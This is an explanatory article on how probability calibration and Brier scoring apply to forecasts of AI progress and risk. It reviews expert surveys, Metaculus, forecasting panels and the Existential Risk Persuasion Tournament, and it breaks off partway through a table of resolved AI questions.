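# Probability calibration as a standard for judging AI forecasts and forecasters

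## What calibration is and how it is measured

Probability calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, about 20% of those they call 20% likely happen, and so on. The idea comes from meteorology. Psychologists later used it to study how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge, political scientists used it to evaluate pundits, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to language models.

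Most forecasts about AI are probabilities too. Researchers answer surveys about when machines will outperform people, prediction platforms publish odds on coming milestones, and tournament participants have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. These forecasts often disagree, so readers may want to know which forecasters have been calibrated in the past. How useful the answer is depends on what calibration measures, and it measures less than people tend to assume.

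### From weather forecasts to the reliability diagram

A single outcome can hardly show that a probability forecast was wrong. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound, since it gave a dry day a 30% chance. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982), the standard review of the psychological research, contrasts this with a judge who gives a probability of .7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out true. Something is clearly wrong with that judge's probabilities. Independence matters because ten forecasts that all depend on the same event are closer to one test than to ten. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that people who get no feedback on outcomes should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

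Weather forecasters had the long runs of similar events that such a test needs. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an earlier version of the same review, describes how W. Ernest Cooke, government astronomer for Western Australia, attached a weight to each of 1,951 predictions in 1906. Those he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. Cooke could evidently tell his more reliable predictions from his less reliable ones, but we can't determine whether he was calibrated because labels such as "doubtful" don't specify a numerical probability.

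To check the calibration of numerical forecasts, an analyst collects many forecasts whose outcomes are known, sorts them into bins by stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and plots the share of events in each bin that happened against the stated probability. The result is called a reliability diagram or, in psychology, a calibration curve. Perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal, because events they call nearly certain happen less often than forecast and events they call nearly impossible happen more often. A curve that lies entirely below the diagonal shows that the forecaster consistently overestimates how likely the event is.

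The paper that gave the field its usual score has an early example. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau:

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often when the stated chance was higher, so the forecasts were informative, but most of the stated chances were far too high. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. By the late 1960s the Bureau's forecasters had largely done so. In data from April 1967 to March 1968, with more than 16,800 forecasts per curve, Lichtenstein and colleagues report an average gap between forecast and observed frequency of only 3 percentage points for the nearest period and 5 for the most distant.

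Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Someone who is perfectly calibrated and makes ten forecasts of 70% will see between five and nine of them come true about 92% of the time, so ten forecasts reveal almost nothing. Even a hundred can be too few. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when 35% would be right and 80% when 70% would be right. They found, preliminarily, that this person could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test. Few people who forecast AI have made forecasts on a hundred resolved questions (questions whose outcome is known and recorded).

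### The Brier score and its parts

Brier wanted a single score that forecasters could not game. Under the scoring systems of his day, forecasters could often do better by "hedging" than by saying what they believed. His score is calculated by taking the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squaring it, and averaging over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The version now usually used for yes-or-no questions counts only one of these errors and runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

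Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score in quite different ways. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the score into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. On a reliability diagram, this gap is the distance from the diagonal. Discrimination is how much a forecaster's probabilities differ between events that happen and events that do not. It is calculated by squaring the difference between the frequency of events in each bin and the overall frequency, then averaging over all forecasts. (Murphy called it "resolution", which is easy to confuse with the resolving of a question.) Outcome uncertainty depends only on the events. If a share *b* of them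 happen, it equals *b*(1 − *b*), which is largest when half of them do.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance and six of them happen, then gives ten other events a 20% chance and two of them happen. Eight of the 20 events happened, an overall frequency of 40%.

- The 80% forecasts missed their frequency by 0.2 and the 20% forecasts hit theirs exactly, so calibration error is the average of 0.04 and 0, or 0.02.
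- The two groups' frequencies, 60% and 20%, each lie 0.2 from the overall 40%, so discrimination is 0.04.
- Outcome uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The Brier score is therefore 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Someone who says 40% all 20 times is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 40% of the events happened. But these forecasts do not separate one event from another, so discrimination is zero. The resulting score of 0.24 is worse than that of the overconfident forecaster, who was more useful despite being less well calibrated.

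Calibration alone is therefore not skill. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. If the forecaster in the example learned to say 60% instead of 80%, the calibration error would vanish and the score would fall to 0.20. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot supply missing discrimination. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn, however, that whoever applies the correction must be confident that the new questions are as difficult as the old ones. That is a lot to assume when a forecaster moves from predicting next month's elections to predicting the next decade of AI.

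Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, which people who compare track records often miss. Someone who says 5% for every question scores below 0.05 on a set where only 5% of the events happen, while someone who says 50% for every question scores 0.25 on a set where half of them happen, even though neither forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster with a very good score may therefore just have answered easy questions.

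### Honest numbers and confident misses

Brier's score has the property he was looking for. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that a forecaster optimises in expectation by stating their true probability. Let that probability be *p* and the stated one *q*. Then:

expected score = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*. This result depends on squaring the error. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 70% would do best to say 100%, and a contest scored that way would encourage forecasters to overstate their certainty.

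Other scores are proper too. The most common alternative is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened. It differs from Brier's mainly in its treatment of a confident miss. Here are the penalties when an event fails to happen (natural logarithms, lower is better):

| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
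| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

A forecaster who is certain and wrong receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score, which has little effect on the average over a long record. Under the logarithmic score the penalty is infinite, and no number of later forecasts can repair the average. The choice of score matters most for rare events. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds only (0.009)², or about 0.00008, to the expected Brier score, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of questions. A good Brier score on ordinary questions therefore gives very little information about whether a person can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

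### Overconfidence

When psychologists tested people who were not weather forecasters, they mostly found overconfidence. The clearest result comes from asking people to estimate an unknown quantity, such as a population or a distance, by naming a range that the truth has only a 1% chance of falling below and a 1% chance of falling above. The truth should then fall outside the range about 2% of the time. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of the project behind the 1982 review, gives the review's finding that between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. In one of the studies, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis, and 46% of the true values fell outside the students' ranges. Alpert and Raiffa explained the results to later groups and urged them to widen their ranges. These groups did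 better, but in most of them more than a fifth of the true values still fell outside.

People are most overconfident on hard questions and can even be underconfident on easy ones, because they adjust their confidence to the difficulty, but not by enough. Knowing the subject does not correct this. When Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students general-knowledge and psychology questions of equal difficulty, the students were no better calibrated in their own field. Frequent feedback seems to help more. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and National Weather Service forecasters as groups with little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right.

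Surveys about AI often ask for this kind of range, such as the years by which a capability has a 10% and a 90% chance of existing. The questions are hard, and respondents get feedback late or never. Based on the laboratory evidence, their ranges are probably too narrow, though answering trivia about populations is quite different from forecasting a technology.

### Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

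The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied these methods to professional forecasts of world events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on about 29,000 predictions from 284 subject-matter experts. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a later article by Tetlock and colleagues, the questions covered topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately, so a "fence sitter" who always gave cautious, middling probabilities could be perfectly calibrated and still discriminate poorly.

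In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock described the experts as "pretty seriously overconfident". They were popularly said to forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's later *Superforecasting* notes that this only meant "random". A small subset of the experts did somewhat better than chance. Tetlock called them foxes, people who draw on many ideas and doubt each of them, as opposed to hedgehogs, who explain everything by one big idea.

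The study had about a hundred predictions per expert. That was ample data for comparing groups but, if the simulation by Lichtenstein and colleagues is a guide, not much for judging any one person's calibration.

In his next project, Tetlock tried to find good forecasters and make them better. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which rival research teams forecast geopolitical events, with around 100 to 150 questions a year. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, entered thousands of volunteers, most of them talented amateurs with no special knowledge of the subject. The team scored them by Brier's rule, trained some of them in probabilistic reasoning, and chose the most accurate each year to work together as "superforecasters". Their accuracy generally held up the next year, whereas it should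 have fallen if they had reached the top by luck. Tetlock said the data suggest "it's possible to spot talent and cultivate talent".

Calibration was also good, and not only among the elite. Over three years, the volunteers' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. They were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, mainly in their most confident forecasts. As news came in, their accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate. They were much better calibrated than the experts of 2005. The volunteers may have been better forecasters, but they also had shorter-range questions, could revise their answers, and soon learned how they had done, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from their skill.

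Organisers of later tournaments on AI kept the same format and scoring and recruited some of the same superforecasters. But they lacked a steady supply of outcomes to score forecasts against, because many of the events that matter most in AI are decades away or may never happen.

### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) gave another reason to doubt the value of a calibrated record. It proved that a forecaster who may randomise can be sure of becoming calibrated on any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent to prevent it. The method uses only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, with no knowledge of the subject being forecast.

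Randomising is essential. If an opponent controls the rain and sees each forecast before deciding, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that the forecasts then miss by at least 50 percentage points forever. An opponent who knows that a forecaster follows a fixed rule, and knows the rule, can do the same without seeing the forecasts, by working them out in advance. Rolling a die to choose the forecast prevents this, as long as the opponent has to decide on the weather before seeing the result.

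In rough outline, the forecaster chooses from a fixed grid of probabilities, say every whole percentage, and keeps a tally of the results for each. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a forecast of 40%. Then 40% has been too low, and dry days with that forecast would improve its record. If some value on the grid has a good record so far, the forecaster uses it. If none has, 0% must have been too low and 100% too high, so somewhere between them are two neighbours, say 40% and 41%, of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks between these two at random, with odds that depend on how far off each has been. Rain would make the lower value's record worse and the higher value's better, a dry day would do the opposite, and on average the two effects nearly cancel. Over a long enough run, the errors shrink towards zero, to within the spacing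 of the grid.

Foster and Hart (2023) conclude that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. They give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right. Another says 50% every day, which requires knowing only how often it rains. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

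The result therefore undermines the inference that a calibrated forecaster understands the subject. Bad calibration is still a fault, and arguably a less excusable one, because a mechanical procedure can remove it. The result does not undermine the Brier score as a whole, because the score also rewards discrimination, which reflects knowledge of the subject and is not guaranteed by the procedure.

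The guarantee also improves slowly as forecasts accumulate. With the classic method, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many forecasts, and the forecaster has to learn the outcome of each before making the next. Someone who gives a single date for the arrival of human-level AI has no such sequence, so there is no reason to suspect them of using Foster and Vohra's trick, but also no way to check their calibration on such questions.

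## How surveys, public platforms and individual predictors have done

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, but most older predictions give a date without a probability, so nobody can check their calibration.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetime. They compared each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no sign of a correlation.

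The inventor Ray Kurzweil made enough predictions with dates for a hit rate to be calculated, though the rate depends heavily on who grades them. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated only about 42% of his 2009 predictions true or weakly true, and about a quarter of those for 2019. Because Kurzweil attached no probabilities, we couldn't tell whether he was overconfident even if graders agreed on his hit rate.

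Early AI forecasts also varied more than their reputation suggests. The familiar story that experts have always promised AI in 20 years relies on a few famous quotations. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, thought later accounts had exaggerated it, and found few experts after 1973 who treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

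### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, collected probabilities in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In 2016 Grace asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a high-school essay and winning the World Series of Poker. In one version of the survey, respondents were asked for the years by which each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to.

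Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023. He allowed labs a year to implement each task, so he took the chance that the experts had given for 5.5 years after the survey. Where that point fell between two stated years he used the lower probability, and he set anything below 10% to 10%. His table of judgments gives these counts:

| Chance after rounding | Milestones | Judged met |
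|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

He estimated that the experts had expected about 9 milestones to be met, and he judged that 10 were. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if all their timelines had been 1.5 times longer, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times shorter. When he randomly reassigned the dates among the milestones, the score was 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest.

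That evidence is weaker than the gap between 0.21 and 0.31 makes it look. The 0.31 came from a single random assignment, and the average over all possible assignments of the same rounded forecasts is about 0.27. Murphy's partition of the score weakens the evidence further. For these counts, calibration error is 0.018, discrimination is 0.021 and outcome uncertainty is 0.215. The first two almost cancel, so someone who said 31% for every milestone would have scored about the same as the experts, though they would have needed to know in advance that 31% of the milestones would be met. Poker alone accounts for about 70% of the discrimination. Interpolating between the stated years gives a score of about 0.22, so rounding doesn't explain the weak result.

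The experts therefore got the overall pace about right but showed little ability to tell which tasks would come first. Even this result depends on disputed judgments about which milestones were met. Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted the high-school essay as met, but Levermore did not. Changing that one judgment raises the rounded Brier score to about 0.24. Levermore called his judgments "somewhat subjective" and gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 milestones met.

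### The 2022 survey

When Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, the forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new median date and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

Some of the nine milestones had already been met before the survey. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027. They may have assumed that a question about an existing ability must mean something harder. Alexander checked this against five milestones that ChatGPT was the first system to meet, when it came out about three months after the survey. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

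Alexander suspects that respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than predicting a date. "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. Someone who similarly says "six years" for any moderately hard task would look accurate in the 2016 survey but badly wrong in the 2022 one. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between the zero years expected if respondents had a fixed date in mind and the six expected if they always gave the same number of years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the later surveys by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares 18 tasks with 2016 and finds that the predicted dates for 15 of them had moved later. If Alexander is right, the good result of 2016 owed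 a lot to when the survey happened to be run.

### How the wording changes the dates

Half of the survey's respondents name the year by which an event has a given chance of happening, and the other half give its chance of happening by a given year. The answers should agree, but the second format produces later dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the 2023 forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years in the first format and within 34 years in the second.

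A still larger gap appears between two descriptions of full automation. One question asks when unaided machines will do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asks when this will hold for every *occupation*:

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap between the two dates. The questions differed in that the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the one about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the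 wording ruled that out. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi argues that the two dates cannot both make sense and that readers should mostly disregard the one for occupations.

If the two questions describe the same event, at most one set of answers can be calibrated, and we can know this without waiting for the outcome. The headline date also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each respondent's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgment calls.

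According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts deliberately varies the wording of its questions to find out how sensitive the answers are, and it advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, which is respectable for a survey of this kind. But even if the sample is representative, the researchers in it may never have thought much about the question.

### Metaculus and the benchmark contests

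Forecasters on public platforms choose their questions, can update their answers and receive scores. Metaculus, the longest-running of these platforms for AI, combines forecasts from thousands of volunteers. In 2023 it analysed its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, partly in reply to a claim that its record was "near chance". The community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. A second version, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result further from 50% (extremizing), scored 0.182.

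Both beat the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, but that is easy to beat. If 29% of the questions had resolved "yes", someone who said 29% every time would also have scored 0.207. Metaculus simulated how a perfectly calibrated community would have done, and in nearly a quarter of the runs it scored worse than 0.207. The analysts therefore said that the actual score was compatible with perfect calibration, but they did not claim that the forecasts were calibrated. Sixty-four questions are too few to establish that, and the simulation assumed that the outcomes were independent. If the outcomes were correlated, the questions provide even less evidence.

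The evidence was better for the 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these with a relative of the Brier score that averages over every possible threshold. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range, and a gap that large almost never occurred by chance in resampled data. Again, this shows that the forecasters knew something, but not that they were calibrated.

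Alexander cites a separate comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, covering 1,373 Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule on the full set and on the AI questions, but by less on AI (a score difference of 0.88, against 1.25 for all questions). AI may be harder to forecast than other topics, or Metaculus may pose harder questions about it.

Contests run by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave an early sign that forecasters might underestimate AI progress. In 2021, he asked paid forecasters to predict scores on four machine-learning benchmarks a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected a top score of about 13% by June 2022, but the best system reached about 50%. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though they overestimated progress on robustness to adversarial images.

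### Two panels on measurable progress

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the following year. The 421 participants were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, published the results with the AI Digest and others. On the seven questions with numerical answers, participants could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

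| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
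| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If a group is calibrated, each outcome has an even chance of landing above the median, so seven independent outcomes are like seven coin tosses. Of the 128 possible sequences, 21 have five heads, seven have six and one has seven. Five or more heads therefore come up 23% of the time, so this result is very little evidence of bias. Two of the five outcomes were also very close to the median, and slightly different testing could have put them below it.

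The intervals also look well calibrated. About 77% of them contained the outcome, close to the 80% that participants intended and far better than the result for the Harvard students in the first section. But the roughly 900 intervals concern only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown slightly more slowly, many of them would have changed from wrong to right at once.

Three yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models can also be scored. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and all three events happened. The resulting Brier score is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to support a conclusion.

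Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of short-range questions gave no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in summer 2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median shows neither.

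LEAP's panel has mostly underestimated the speed of measurable AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the panel, compared his own forecasts with what happened. He had forecast a top FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

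The panel also underestimated progress on the time horizons measured by METR, which evaluates AI systems. A time horizon of three hours at 80% means that a model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest such horizon by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought this was on track.

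Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell inside his stated intervals and that the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. This is one person scoring his own forecasts, but he erred in the same direction as the panel. Not all forecasts erred this way. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

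### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts added a survey question about AI taking a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and being able to "solve one without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance that AI could do the task within 27 years, or by about 2050.

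In December 2024, 1,580 researchers answered another AI Impacts survey (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median for this question was about 2054. The date had moved further away during a year of rapid progress and was now almost exactly 30 years off, matching Platt's law. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

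Nearly everyone else also underestimated the speed of progress. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports their median as 60% by 2040. Todd had estimated 7% by the end of 2027. The median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, although that question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 forecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

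This is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems. From a median of 2054, we know only that researchers gave the breakthrough less than a 50% chance of happening by 2026, not how much less. The forecasters who said 5% receive a Brier penalty of 0.90, close to the maximum, but a calibrated forecaster who says 5% should see the event happen one time in 20. Low forecasts had also been right before. For example, on another Metaculus question, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance to a solution before July 2025, and there was none. All of these groups were forecasting the same breakthrough, so their misses in 2026 amount to a single miss.

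### Many misses or one surprise

Alexander thinks AI is an anomaly among forecasting topics, because the best forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. He adds that some experts don't agree there is a problem, and the disagreement is partly about how to count.

AI outcomes are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. A better model raises all five scores, and probably its maker's revenue too. If a single factor determined every outcome, all seven outcomes would land above a calibrated forecaster's medians half the time and below them the other half. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all seven landing above the medians would be 1 in 128.

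Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If *n* outcomes all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the AI Digest's seven numbers are worth fewer than two. Even a correlation of 0.1 would cut Metaculus's 64 questions to about nine. These correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones well, but they show how quickly a respectable sample can vanish.

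Todd's account of his own errors partly fits this picture. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, but the faster progress continued, which made several of his forecasts too slow at once. The second cause he names was a mistake. He hadn't appreciated that on these benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. That would have made his forecasts too slow on any test with a low starting score, whether or not the faster progress lasted.

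Correlation is also no excuse for the 2022 survey respondents who predicted things that had already happened. Forecasters who know that outcomes move together should make their intervals wide enough that even a shared surprise usually falls inside them. When eight milestones arrive before the dates by which respondents gave them a 10% chance, correlation may mean that the eight misses count as only one, but the respondents still gave that one less than a 10% chance.

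A fairer test counts periods instead of questions. Outcomes within one year may all share a cause, but a forecaster who sees that year's results can adjust before the next. If the errors are still in the same direction, the forecaster is failing to learn, and correlation within each year does not excuse the errors. By this count, the record is short and mixed. The 2016 survey's forecasts got the pace of progress about right for six years. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress on two benchmarks and overestimated it on another. The 2022 survey's forecasts were far too slow, the AI Digest's readers were close in 2025, and LEAP's forecasts were too slow in 2026. These five tests of different people are enough to suspect a tendency to underestimate progress, but not to measure it.

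The latest news doesn't weaken the suspicion. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described one of the fastest courses for AI that anyone had seriously proposed. Its authors are among the people least likely to underestimate AI, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the current speed-up due to AI "very unexpected". Using METR's estimates, they put the speed-up five months ahead of their own scenario, and all of them now expect AI to be able to replace a leading lab's human researchers sometime in 2027.

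The two readings call for different corrections. Forecasters should move their dates earlier if they consistently expect progress to be too slow, but if they were caught out by one large surprise, they should widen their intervals in both directions, because the next surprise could be a slowdown. Todd says he had corrected his two errors by the end of 2025 and his forecasts have been more accurate since, but less than a year of fast progress cannot show whether he would also have predicted a slowdown.

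## Superforecasters, AI experts and risks that cannot yet be scored

Most of the forecasts discussed so far could be checked within a few years. It will take decades to learn whether AI causes human extinction, and if it does, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people short-term and long-term questions, partly to find out whether accuracy on the short-term questions shows whose long-term forecasts to trust.

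### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. (Some summaries swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions.)

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the set-up to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024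 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, and gave prizes for persuasive arguments.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

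"Extinction" here includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The 1% and 6% figures that people sometimes quote from the tournament are for extinction from any cause.

The experts' 3% is the median forecast of only 29 volunteers. About 500 people applied, and Karger called the resulting group a convenience sample. According to the full report, as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers. People who already worried about AI were therefore probably overrepresented among the experts.

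The experts and superforecasters did agree about the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, which both groups put at about 0.004% by 2100. Forecasters can start from geological and astronomical records when they estimate that risk, but they have nothing similar for AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the prizes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so more people might have changed their minds if everyone had stayed.

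### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of the results concerned AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
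| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
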